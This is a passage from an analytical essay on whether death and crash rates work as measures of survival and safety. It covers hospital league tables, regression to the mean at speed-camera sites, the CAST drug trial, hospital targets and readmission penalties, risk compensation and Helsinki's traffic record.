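Hip replacement needed 2,668 cases because so few patients die of it. If the usual risk is three in a thousand, a hospital that replaces 300 hips should expect about one death. A hospital with twice the risk should expect about two, but a hospital with the usual risk will often have two by chance.

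The most direct test of selection is to pick the hospitals with the best possible score and check their later results. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* reported such a test by Dimick's group, which looked at hospitals that had recorded no deaths from a given operation. These hospitals' later death rates were mostly about the same as other hospitals'. For lung cancer surgery, for example, their rate was 5.1%, against 5.3% elsewhere. But for pancreatic cancer surgery, they did significantly worse, at 11.2% against 8.7%.

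This is worse than the simple regressional model allows. In that model, every score contains the same amount of noise, and a better score always predicts at least a slightly better result. But the hospitals with no recorded deaths had treated fewer patients, so their death rates were noisier. At a risk of 8.7%, a hospital that performs ten operations has a 40% chance of recording no deaths, while one that performs a hundred has almost no chance. Choosing perfect scores therefore means choosing small hospitals, and if small hospitals are also less practised at a difficult operation, the best score can point to a worse hospital even when nobody cheats.

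Researchers have found several ways to get more information out of few deaths. *Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2006) examined whether a hospital's deaths from other operations help in judging its results for a given operation. It covered 11 high-risk operations among patients of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2009) combined each hospital's death rate with its number of cases. For all six operations studied, the combination predicted later death rates better than either number alone. By 2010, Medicare's public website for comparing hospitals was also using shrinkage in its death rates for medical conditions.

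Shrinkage protects good surgeons from bad luck, but it can also hide a dangerous hospital. If the hospital is small, its estimate will be close to the average, because its few deaths can't outweigh what is known about hospitals in general.

### Crash sites chosen after bad years

Road engineers usually look for the worst scores because they want to treat dangerous places. According to a presentation published by the International Transport Forum, the British government's criteria for installing a speed camera between 2000 and 2007 included thresholds of four fatal or serious collisions and eight injury collisions per kilometre in three years.

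Such a rule selects partly for bad luck. If 1,000 identical stretches of road each average five collisions every three years, about 133 of them will have eight or more in a given three years by chance, with an average of 8.9. In the next three years they will average five again, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If cameras were installed there in between, they would seem to have cut collisions by 44% even if they had no effect. Real roads do differ, so only the part of a high count that is due to luck will usually disappear.

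In 2004, the British government told Parliament that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by 40% at camera sites (Hansard, 2004). A year later, Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues published a fuller evaluation, *The national safety camera programme*, which covered 38 areas over four years. After allowing for the national trend, they found 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured and 22% fewer injury collisions. They stated that these figures did not account for regression to the mean.

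The simplest remedy is to collect a new baseline. Transport Scotland notes that the ideal "before" period would begin after officials had chosen a site, because the luck that got the site chosen would not affect the new count. But this rarely happens, since it means leaving a seemingly deadly road untreated for three more years. Engineers usually estimate how much luck affected the original count instead.

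### The empirical Bayes correction

The method road engineers use is called *empirical Bayes*. They first fit a model to many similar roads, which predicts how many crashes to expect at a site from such things as its traffic, length and junctions. They then combine that prediction with the site's own record:

expected crashes = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted)

The number k, the *overdispersion*, describes how much the true long-run averages differ among sites for which the model makes the same prediction. One may have a blind bend, for instance, that the model ignores. If the prediction is μ, these true averages have a variance of kμ², while Poisson luck adds a variance of μ. The weight on the observed count is then

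1 − w = kμ² / (kμ² + μ)

which is the variance of the goal divided by the variance of the score, the same fraction as in the formula for normally distributed noise. The more similar the sites really are, the less attention an engineer should pay to one site's bad record.

Suppose the model predicts 4 crashes at a site, the site had 10, and k is 0.25. Then w = 1 / (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 0.5, and the expected number is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. If the site has 7 crashes after treatment, the fall of 3 does not show that the treatment worked, because 7 crashes were expected without it. If the site has 5, the estimated reduction is 29%, measured from the expected 7, rather than the 50% obtained by comparing with the earlier 10.

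Even this corrected figure means little for a single site, because a road with a true average of 7 crashes will record 4 or fewer about one time in six. In *Guidance on Use of Speed Camera Transparency Data*, Allsop (2013) advises analysing at least about ten cameras together, and preferably several tens.

The result also depends on which roads count as similar. If the comparison roads in the example were more dangerous, so that the model predicted 6 crashes instead of 4, w would be 0.4 and the expected number 8.4. Luck would then explain a fall of only 1.6. In an earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (2010), Allsop quotes an analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" In an appendix to their work on red-light cameras, Gallagher and Fisher argue that the method doesn't fully correct for regression to the mean.

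### How much of the camera effect was luck?

Linda Mountain and Mike Maher, who helped write the four-year evaluation, applied the correction in an appendix. They had enough data for only 216 urban sites. The correction reduced the fall in fatal or serious collisions from 38.9% to 23.5% at the 52 fixed-camera sites, and from 51.6% to 17.6% at the 164 mobile-camera sites.

These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other understates the role of luck. Suppose the trend alone predicts 100 fatal or serious collisions at the fixed sites, and about 61 happen. After the correction, the expected number falls to 80, so luck accounts for 20 of the 39-collision reduction and the cameras for 19. At the mobile sites, luck accounts for about 41 of the 52-collision reduction and the cameras for only about 10.

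Allsop doubted that these sites were representative, because two-thirds of the fixed-camera sites were in Staffordshire, where the results were unusual. He also objected to the comparison roads, which were ordinary urban roads in six counties. Police and engineers had picked the camera sites partly for a history of speed-related collisions, so he thought their true averages were probably higher than those of the comparison roads. If so, the correction overstated how much of the fall was due to luck.

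Traffic speeds offer a separate check, since a run of unlucky crashes doesn't make the average driver faster. Researchers have found that the number of people killed or seriously injured varies roughly with the cube of average speed. At urban mobile sites, average speed fell by about 3.5%, which predicts a fall of about 10% in these casualties. The uncorrected fall was 34.9%, and Allsop's rough calculation from the appendix reduced it to 9.7%. At urban fixed sites, average speed fell by 16%, which predicts a fall of 41%, between the corrected 29.8% and the uncorrected 46.8%. The speed data therefore support a large correction for mobile cameras and a smaller one for fixed cameras.

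Allsop also found direct signs of the selection. Four camera partnerships gave him the number of fatal or serious casualties or collisions at their sites for two successive three-year periods. The total rose from 757 in the first period to 910 in the second, which was used as the baseline. The national trend would have lowered it to about 681. Choosing sites after bad years would produce a rise of that size just before the cameras arrived, though some of the roads may really have become more dangerous. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) also found some evidence of regression to the mean in the records of 50 mobile camera sites in North Yorkshire and York.

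Allsop's 2013 study used longer records to avoid having to find comparison roads. He took annual collisions near 551 fixed cameras from 1990 to 2010, divided them by the total for the surrounding area to remove the trend, and estimated collisions separately for the years that had led to each site's selection. He compared the years after installation with the years before that selection period. Fatal or serious collisions were 22% lower (95% confidence interval 17% to 27%), and injury collisions were 14% lower. These estimates assume a year's delay between the decision and the camera, which Allsop preferred. When he assumed instead that officials had used the last three years before installation, the fall in fatal or serious collisions was 27%.

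This lowered the national estimate. In 2010, Allsop had concluded that cameras prevented about 800 deaths and serious injuries a year. In the RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives*, he writes that the newer analysis would have given about 420 and deserves more weight, though he would still have taken the older figure into account. Both studies found that casualties were about a third higher in the years used for choosing sites than in other years before the cameras were installed. A return to normal would therefore reduce casualties by about 25% even without a camera.

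The RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) acknowledges that the figures for 26 Staffordshire cameras were wrong, although removing them leaves the 22% unchanged and lowers the 14% only to 13%. It also describes an analysis by Dave Finney, who concluded that cameras in Thames Valley had increased fatal or serious collisions. Allsop reworked his data in a similar way and still found a reduction, but of 6–10% rather than his original 14%.

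Studies with other designs also find that cameras help. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017) reports that a comparison of 771 English camera sites with 4,787 randomly sampled points on the road network found 30% fewer collisions. A London study that Allsop reviewed in 2010 matched 77 camera sites with control sites that had similar traffic and collision histories, and attributed a 21% fall in fatal or serious collisions to the cameras. The size of the effect varies with place and method, but the evidence that cameras reduce collisions is much stronger than the evidence for any one percentage.

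### Verdicts and conditions for repair

The regressional variant is mostly untested for national death and crash rates as measures of survival and safe travel, because people usually follow one country's rate over time instead of selecting the country with the best rate.

Death rates failed as a guide to how well a hospital's or surgeon's future patients would survive, but statisticians *repaired* the measure where there are enough deaths to analyse. Raw league tables remain *damaged*, as do rankings for operations that are rare or that few patients die of. Correcting those rankings properly gives estimates close to the average, which leaves patients little reason to prefer one hospital to another.

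The measure for crash sites, judged against the crashes a road would go on to have, was *repaired* for groups of sites but only weakly for single ones. The repair also helps only when people use it. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data* calls it a common mistake to compare collisions after installation with those in the period immediately before. The article also criticises Transport for London for defending its cameras with the 2005 national evaluation when it had a newer analysis of London's own data.

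These repairs needed many comparable units and a known error distribution. Nobody can tell how unusual a surgeon's or a road's record is without knowing how much surgeons or roads normally differ. The dispute over Mountain and Maher's comparison roads shows how much the answer can change when people disagree about what is comparable. The error distribution is unusually easy to estimate for deaths and crashes, because the Poisson distribution gives the approximate amount of luck from the expected count alone. Statisticians can calculate how often a surgeon expected to lose seven patients will lose only two, but they have no such formula for clerical errors.

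## Why did acting on death rates rarely miss the goal, when acting on surrogates did?

Besides ranking past results, governments, doctors and carmakers intervene to lower death rates, which makes causal failure possible. People often have mistaken theories about what saves lives. If they judge an intervention by counting deaths, the mistake usually shows up because the count doesn't fall, but a surrogate score may improve while more people die.

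Suppose a drug lowers a surrogate, such as cholesterol, by S units. Each unit prevents b deaths per thousand patients, and the drug's other effects, such as liver damage, cause d deaths per thousand. Then

change in deaths = d − b × S

A doctor who measures only cholesterol learns S, but not b or d. Suppose the drug lowers cholesterol by 10 units and the doctor believes b is 0.5, so she expects 5 fewer deaths per thousand patients. If the drug's other effects kill 8 per thousand, deaths will rise by 3 per thousand even though every patient's test result has improved. Or b may be zero, because a third factor causes both high cholesterol and death. A count of all deaths includes every way the drug causes or prevents them, even ways nobody has thought of.

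People who aim at death rates don't necessarily choose better policies, but they have a better chance of discovering that a policy failed.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, may then contract before it has filled, producing an extra beat that pumps too little blood. Doctors knew that such beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). Patients with these extra beats were also more likely to die. There was thus both a plausible mechanism and a real correlation linking the beats to death, and doctors often gave these patients drugs to suppress the beats (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide,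 or Placebo*).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, saved lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987. According to a trial record published by Veeva, a software company, doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The researchers had therefore confirmed that the drugs worked on the surrogate before they began counting deaths.

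In April 1989, they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because more patients were dying on the drugs than on placebo. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reproduces the summary of the final report on these two drugs, which lists the following deaths after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
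| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Patients on the drugs had a death rate of 8.3%, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. But the drug group also had 12 more deaths from other heart causes than the placebo group, mainly from shock after another heart attack, so counting only arrhythmia deaths would have missed part of the harm.

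Fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in patients on a drug and patients on placebo, so these less serious events gave no warning. Doctors in ordinary practice could hardly have noticed the extra deaths either. After a year, 10% of patients on a drug had died, compared with 5% of those on placebo, so a doctor treating twenty such patients would have expected two deaths instead of one. It took a trial with hundreds of patients in each group to distinguish that difference from bad luck.

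The early results exaggerated the harm somewhat. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reported a preliminary figure of 3.6 times as many arrhythmia deaths on the drugs, but the final counts give a ratio of about 2.6. Researchers tend to stop a trial when the difference between the groups looks unusually large, so part of that first figure was probably luck, like part of the crash count on roads that get cameras after a bad year.

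The trial continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers tried to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

The final report on encainide and flecainide says that nobody knew why the drugs killed people. Suppressing extra heartbeats may have saved some patients while the drugs' other effects killed more, or it may have saved nobody. The death count would be the same either way. But the failure was clearly causal, because fewer extra beats meant a lower risk of death in untreated patients but not in those whose beats these drugs had suppressed. If heart damage caused both the extra beats and the deaths, the drugs removed a sign of the damage without repairing it, and were also poisonous. Judged against survival,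 the number of extra beats was *damaged* as a target for treatment, and the American College of Cardiology concluded that doctors should stop treating patients solely to suppress extra beats.

Philosophers disagree about the trial's wider lesson. Howick gives the usual account, that the trial shows statistical evidence is a better guide to treatment than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case can't show that reasoning about mechanisms is inferior in general. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors also applied the trial's result too broadly, extending it to kinds of heart disease that the researchers never studied.

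Surrogates don't always fail so badly. Cancer researchers often use tumour shrinkage, or a delay in tumour growth, as a surrogate for survival. In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) collected 65 estimates of how closely treatments' effects on such surrogates correlated with their effects on survival. About half of the correlations were low, and just under a quarter were high. A doctor therefore needs evidence for the particular surrogate, which has to come from counting deaths in earlier trials.

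### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

Targets for how a hospital works, such as waiting times, are also surrogates if the goal is survival. From 2004, the English government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, when the average payment for treating a patient was $140.

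*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found that the waiting-time target saved lives, even though such pressure might well have harmed patients. A medical student had complained that staff knew patients only by how long they had been waiting.

Gruber and colleagues had no untreated group to compare with, because the policy applied to every public hospital, and no systematic waiting times from before it began. But the records showed a large spike in departures just before four hours. They used a *bunching* method, which estimated the distribution of waiting times without the target by assuming that patients in the spike would otherwise have left somewhat later. They estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the four-hour mark to before it.

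They then compared deaths with the number expected if the target had changed when patients left but not what happened to them. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days were 14% lower. After a year the reduction was 3%, but most of the benefit could have lasted. Suppose 100 of these patients would have died within 30 days and 400 within a year. If 14 were saved in the first month and 12 of them were still alive at the end of the year, deaths would be 14% lower at 30 days and 3% lower at one year.

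Hospitals also distorted their decisions to meet the target. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, but the additional patients received little extra treatment on the wards, so Gruber and colleagues concluded that the admissions were "placeholders" to stop the clock. These admissions raised the government's payments for inpatients by about 5%.

The shorter waits, rather than changes in admissions, seem to have saved the lives. The target's effect on waiting times varied with how sick patients were, but its effect on their chance of admission was about the same. When the wards were crowded, its effect on admissions differed, but its effect on waiting times was about the same. The effect on deaths varied with how sick patients were and hardly at all with crowding, as the effect on waiting times did. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers acknowledge that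 this comparison is not itself causal evidence.

The main estimate holds only if staff did not hurry patients who were already more likely to survive. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in the characteristics they could observe, but doctors can see things that the records omit. A later study of more than five million patients in England at least supports the link between waiting and death. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports that the study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

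On this evidence, the four-hour measure remained a reliable guide to survival, though not to who needed a hospital bed. Anyone who looked only at the placeholder admissions could reasonably have concluded that the target had failed.

### Did penalties for readmission kill patients?

In October 2012, Medicare in the United States began cutting payments to hospitals if too many patients were readmitted within 30 days of leaving. The penalties first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. According to the *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the aim was to spare patients the burden of returning and taxpayers the cost. A hospital can achieve this by treating patients better the first time, but it can also lower its readmission rate by turning away people who need to come back. If many hospitals had done that, we would expect more patients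 to have died.

Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, studied 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals and adjusted for how sick the patients were. Between the years before the programme and the years with penalties, the readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6% and the share who died within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%. But death rates may have been rising already, for reasons unrelated to Medicare's penalties.

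To allow for this, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared changes in death rates across four periods, two before the programme and two after its announcement, using 8.3 million hospital stays. Among heart-failure patients, the death rate in the 30 days after discharge had risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two earlier periods. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 points once the penalties began. The last rise was 0.25 points larger than the rise before the programme, or one extra death for every 400 patients discharged. Deaths from pneumonia followed a similar pattern, but deaths from heart attack did not. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals had turned them away.

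However, when Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of *admission*, they found no significant increase over the earlier trend for any of the three conditions. The economist Atul Gupta (not the Gupta of the heart-failure study) explains how this could happen in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*. Suppose 5 of 100 patients die in hospital and 8 of the other 95 die within a month of going home. If better care keeps two more patients alive until discharge and one of them dies at home, the death rate after discharge rises from 8.4% to 9.3%, even though total deaths fall from 13 to 12. Deaths after discharge are real deaths, but counting only those leaves out the lives a hospital saves by preventing deaths before discharge.

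This can't explain everything about heart failure. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, report that deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge rose from 12.7% of heart-failure patients in 2006 to 13.6% in 2014, before adjustment for how sick they were. MedPAC offers another explanation, that admitted patients were sicker because doctors treated milder cases outside hospital. Heart-failure admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016. After adjusting for severity, MedPAC found that death rates fell for all three conditions. But it concedes that hospitals may have recorded more diagnoses per patient, which makes patients look sicker in the records, so the adjustment could hide a real increase in deaths.

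Khera and colleagues examined whether the monthly trend in deaths changed when the government announced the programme or introduced the penalties. For deaths after discharge, they found no significant change at either date, and the rise in heart-failure deaths seemed to have begun in 2007, so they concluded that there was no evidence of harm. But their estimate for heart failure is rather imprecise. After the announcement, the monthly rise grew by 0.006 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015). At the upper limit, the death rate would be 0.45 points higher by the end of the 30 months before penalties began. The average increase over those months would be about 0.22 points, which is the size of the increase that Wadhera and colleagues found for the same stage. In Khera and colleagues' data, the decline in heart-failure deaths inside hospitals also nearly stopped after the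 announcement, then resumed under the penalties.

Comparing hospitals should give better evidence than comparing years. Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2018), in *National Heart Failure Mortality Trends under Medicare Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that heart-failure deaths rose in parallel at hospitals that Medicare penalized and at those it didn't. Atul Gupta objects to such simple comparisons because every eligible hospital had reason to fear a penalty, and hospitals penalized after an unlucky period would tend to improve anyway. He instead used 2006–2007 data to predict which hospitals were most likely to be penalized. His *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties and finds that they also reduced deaths from heart attack. His earlier draft had found no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or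 pneumonia. But better care explained only about half of the fall in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively.

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, doubt that the penalties did much. A hospital pays nothing until its readmissions exceed the expected number, and beyond that point the penalty grows with each one. If penalties change behaviour, later readmissions should bend at the same point. Ziedan and Kaestner found little sign of this, and argue that most earlier studies used methods that can't establish cause. They also doubt that hospitals know how to prevent readmissions, and a randomized trial, *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, gives that doubt some support. Educating patients before discharge and telephoning them twice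 afterwards did not reduce readmissions. Deaths rose slightly but significantly, for no obvious reason.

The evidence is against a large rise in total deaths, but a small rise among heart-failure patients remains possible. It is therefore unclear whether the readmission rate is a good guide to survival. It looks like it has become a worse guide to the quality of care if Gupta is right about selective admission. The deaths in CAST settled the matter within two years because patients were assigned the drugs at random and the difference was nearly five percentage points. The disputed difference here is about a quarter of a point, and the penalties were not assigned at random.

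### Safer cars and riskier drivers

A safety device can also fail because of how people respond to it. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel better protected take more risks. He concluded that this had cancelled virtually all the benefit of the safety devices the American government had required in new cars. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved the lives of people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

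To see how the cancellation could work, suppose 100 people die on the roads each year, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. A new device halves the risk of dying in a crash for people inside the car. If nobody drives differently, deaths fall to 60. If drivers respond by crashing 30% more often, 52 people die in cars and 26 on foot, 78 in all. If crashes rose by 67%, the device would save no lives overall. Its crash-test rating would be the same in each case, because the test doesn't measure how people drive. A count of all road deaths, including pedestrians, would show the difference.

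Later researchers could therefore test Peltzman's claim with death counts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as their belt laws and belt use changed. They found that belts reduced total road deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. Drivers may respond differently to a device they notice more than a belt. The long fall in American road deaths per mile also shows that riskier driving hasn't cancelled every improvement. But it doesn't show whether Peltzman was right about the rules he studied, because roads, medical care and drunk driving changed over the same decades.

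### What death counts cannot do

A national death rate alone isn't enough to work out why it changed. For example, nobody can tell from the infant death rate how much of its fall came from cleaner water, antibiotics or richer parents. A useless policy can look successful if it begins while deaths are falling for another reason. The count is still accurate, but officials who take credit for the fall may then spend money on the wrong thing. Finding the cause requires a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random.

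Counting deaths is also slow and expensive. If 5% of patients normally die within a year, a trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that lowers this to 4%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Doctors can check within a few days whether a drug suppresses extra heartbeats, so surrogates remain attractive. For some harms, even a huge trial would take too long. If a campaign stops teenagers from smoking, most of the lung cancer deaths it prevents would have happened decades later, so a government that judged the campaign by deaths would get the result too late to use it.

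Death counts also leave out harms such as the non-fatal accidents Peltzman described, so a policy can lower a death rate and still leave people worse off. This is a causal failure if the goal is health or safety in general.

The infant, all-cause and road death rates and the rate of fatal airline accidents *held* against the causal variant as measures of survival and safe travel, provided that officials recorded the deaths honestly. They held mainly because they count deaths or fatal accidents directly, so they could stay accurate even if governments and carmakers were wrong about what saves lives. Narrower counts, such as deaths from arrhythmia or deaths after discharge, are less protected because a policy can shift deaths into categories that aren't counted.

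## Were these measures ever pushed to extremes?

A death count can reveal that a policy fails to save lives, but not that it saves them in a way nobody would accept. A government could end road deaths by banning travel, and the count would accurately fall to zero. This would be an extremal failure, which depends on how far people push a measure, and "push" can mean two different things.

Ministries, hospitals and road authorities have often reached extreme values, but almost always by ordinary means. An extreme *value* is a score far outside past experience, such as a lower death rate than any country has recorded before. Extreme *means* are ways of reaching a score that change the world so much that the measure may no longer track the goal. A basketball coach can raise his team's average height to 6'10" by searching longer among healthy players or by recruiting men with pituitary disorders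 like Robert Wadlow's, but only the healthy players can run.

### Very low rates by ordinary means

The American infant death rate has fallen to about 5.5 per 1,000 births, but Japan, Finland and a few other countries have reached about two, a rate no country had reached by 1915. They did it with clean water, vaccination, trained midwives, regular check-ups in pregnancy and good hospital wards for newborns. Finland also gives expectant mothers a box of baby clothes or a cash grant if they have a check-up early in pregnancy.

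The countries with the lowest infant death rates also have low death rates among small children. If doctors were merely keeping dying babies alive until just after their first birthday, the deaths would reappear among one-year-olds.

Road deaths have reached similar extremes. Sweden and Norway had 19 road deaths per million people in 2025, compared with 43 across Europe, according to ERR News' *European Commission* (2026). The United States had 118 per million in 2020. New York City had 205 traffic deaths in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1910 but only one fewer than in 2018, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026).

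### Helsinki's year without a traffic death

Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people, had no traffic deaths from July 2024 to July 2025. At Finland's national rate for 2025, a population of that size would have had about 23, though city traffic is slower than traffic on country roads. In the late 1980s, about 30 people a year died on Helsinki's roads, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site.

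Heinz (2025) reported in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* that Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, put lower speed limits first among the causes of the fall in traffic deaths. More than half of the city's streets now have a limit of 30 km/h (19 mph). A car at 30 km/h carries 44% less energy than one at 40 km/h, so it stops sooner and does less damage to anyone it hits. Utriainen added that lower limits weren't enough on their own. The city also built sites for speed cameras, which the police operate, and encouraged people to use public transport instead of driving.

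*Metropola europeană care nu a înregistrat niciun deces din accidente de circulație*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, also mentions Helsinki's narrower roads and better paths for walking and cycling. The city spent about €35 million on those paths in one year, or 13% of its traffic investment budget.

The best evidence for the speed limits comes from 2004, when the city extended the 30 km/h limit to many more streets. Transport for London's *Achieving Vision Zero*, a case study with text supplied by Helsinki's transport authority, compares 1998–2003 with 2005–2009. Injury collisions fell by 9% on the streets with new limits, relative to streets whose limits stayed the same. Where the limit dropped from 40 to 30 km/h, injuries fell by 19% among pedestrians and 34% among people in vehicles.

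The city lowered limits again in 2019, and injury collisions on all its streets were 29% lower in 2020–2023 than in 2015–2018. But the authority acknowledges that the pandemic and a change in how it collects statistics probably contributed. The 2004 comparison is more convincing because it has a comparison group, although we can't tell from it whether the city chose the streets after unusually bad years.

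Luck also helped Helsinki go twelve months without a traffic death. The city had four deaths in 2024, all by early July. If its true average had been four a year, any given twelve months would have had about a 2% chance of no deaths. Journalists wrote about the streak only after it had happened, which is another way of selecting a lucky score. However, Adevărul reports that Helsinki had gone another nine months in a row without a death by the time a television crew visited. With an average of four a year, 21 months without any deaths would happen about once in 1,100 tries, so the roads had probably become safer than that average implies.

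The zero did not last. In June 2026, a parked tourist bus rolled several dozen metres down a street by Senate Square, in the centre of Helsinki, and hit an elderly woman on a pedestrian crossing. She died in hospital. A 30 km/h limit does not prevent this kind of accident. Police thought the driver might not have set the handbrake properly, according to *Senaatintorin bussiturman uhri kuoli sairaalassa* (2026), a report in the Finnish newspaper Ilkka-Pohjalainen.

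### Why a floor at zero helps

A death count can't go below zero, and zero deaths is also the best possible result for survival. A search for height has no such limit, because a coach can always imagine a taller player.

This rules out the pattern in Garrabrant's example of the circle, where the point that scored highest on the measure was only average on the goal. If an accurate count records what people want to avoid, any policy that gets the best score has also achieved the goal. The floor also limits how far anyone can go beyond familiar conditions. The American infant death rate has fallen by about 94 per 1,000 since 1915 and can fall by only 5.5 more. By contrast, a company that pursues clicks or revenue can keep increasing them indefinitely, into conditions nobody has studied.

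But the death count's floor of zero protects only the goal of preventing deaths. Helsinki still had 277 accidents with injuries in its year without a traffic death, according to Fakti.

Preventing the last few deaths may also require different methods from preventing the earlier ones. Where clean water and vaccines have prevented most infections, many of the infants who still die were born extremely early or with severe malformations. A country can lower its infant death rate by treating these babies better, or by offering scans early in pregnancy, after which some parents choose an abortion. Both methods serve the goal that no child who is born should die, but only better treatment serves the goal that more pregnancies should end with a living child.

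The all-cause death rate can't be brought to zero, because everybody dies eventually. Medicine can only postpone deaths, and no one knows for how long. The question for this measure is how closely survival will track a good life as people live longer.

### Longer lives and healthier lives

Statisticians use *healthy life expectancy* to estimate how much of a longer life people spend in good health. They take the average number of years people live at each age, reduce it by the share of health lost to illness and disability at that age, and add up the results.

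Suppose people live to 80 on average. Illness costs them 5% of their health before 60 and 25% afterwards. Their healthy life expectancy is then

60 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.75 = 72 years

which leaves a gap of 8 years between lifespan and healthy lifespan. Now suppose medicine adds five more years, in which people lose 40% of their health. Those years add 3 to healthy life expectancy, so people live to 85 with 75 healthy years. The gap has grown from 8 years to 10, although everyone has gained.

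Something similar has happened worldwide. The World Health Organization estimates that average life expectancy rose from about 67 years in 2000 to 73 in 2019, while healthy life expectancy rose from about 58 to 63.5. The gap grew by roughly a year, to between nine and ten years, but most of the added time was healthy. The growing gap is sometimes cited as evidence that medicine has begun to prolong sickness instead of life, which these figures don't support. Lifespan would fail as a guide to healthy life, the way Wadlow's height failed as a guide to basketball, only if healthy years stopped rising, or fell, as lives got longer.

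The estimates are rougher than a count of deaths, because researchers have to decide how much health a condition takes away. They do this partly by asking members of the public which of two imaginary patients is healthier. Records of non-fatal illness are also poor in many countries. An error of a year in the gap is therefore quite possible, and would greatly affect how fast it seems to be growing.

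The link between survival and a life the patient values is much weaker for some people at the end of life. A ventilator or a feeding tube can keep a dying patient alive for weeks that the patient would not have wanted. Those weeks count as a success if the goal is survival, but they may be a failure if the goal is a life the patient values. Relatives and doctors often disagree about whether to continue treatment, sometimes in court.

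Pushing hard in this direction could also make the death rate look much better for a while. Suppose American hospitals could postpone every death by one month, but patients would suffer for that extra month. In the first year, hospitals would record only eleven months' worth of deaths. At the 2025 level of 3.09 million, that would be about 257,000 fewer deaths, an 8% fall, which is larger than the one that took the rate to its record low that year. The annual count would then return roughly to its old level, and life expectancy would have risen by only a month.

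Hospitals haven't done this on a large scale. Many patients refuse such treatment, and the law in many countries allows them to. Intensive care is also expensive, and health services that compare the costs of treatments often count a year in poor health as worth less than a healthy one. But some patients do receive it, so institutions have used extreme means to keep people out of the death count mainly at the end of life.

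### American roads in 2020

Extreme conditions can also arise without anyone targeting a measure. During the pandemic, Americans suddenly drove much less. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Crashes in 2020* (Stewart, 2022), a report for NHTSA, gives 2,904 billion miles for the year, 11% fewer than in 2019. This was the sharpest drop since 1943. At the 2019 death rate per mile, about 32,400 people would have died, but 38,824 did, the most since 2007.

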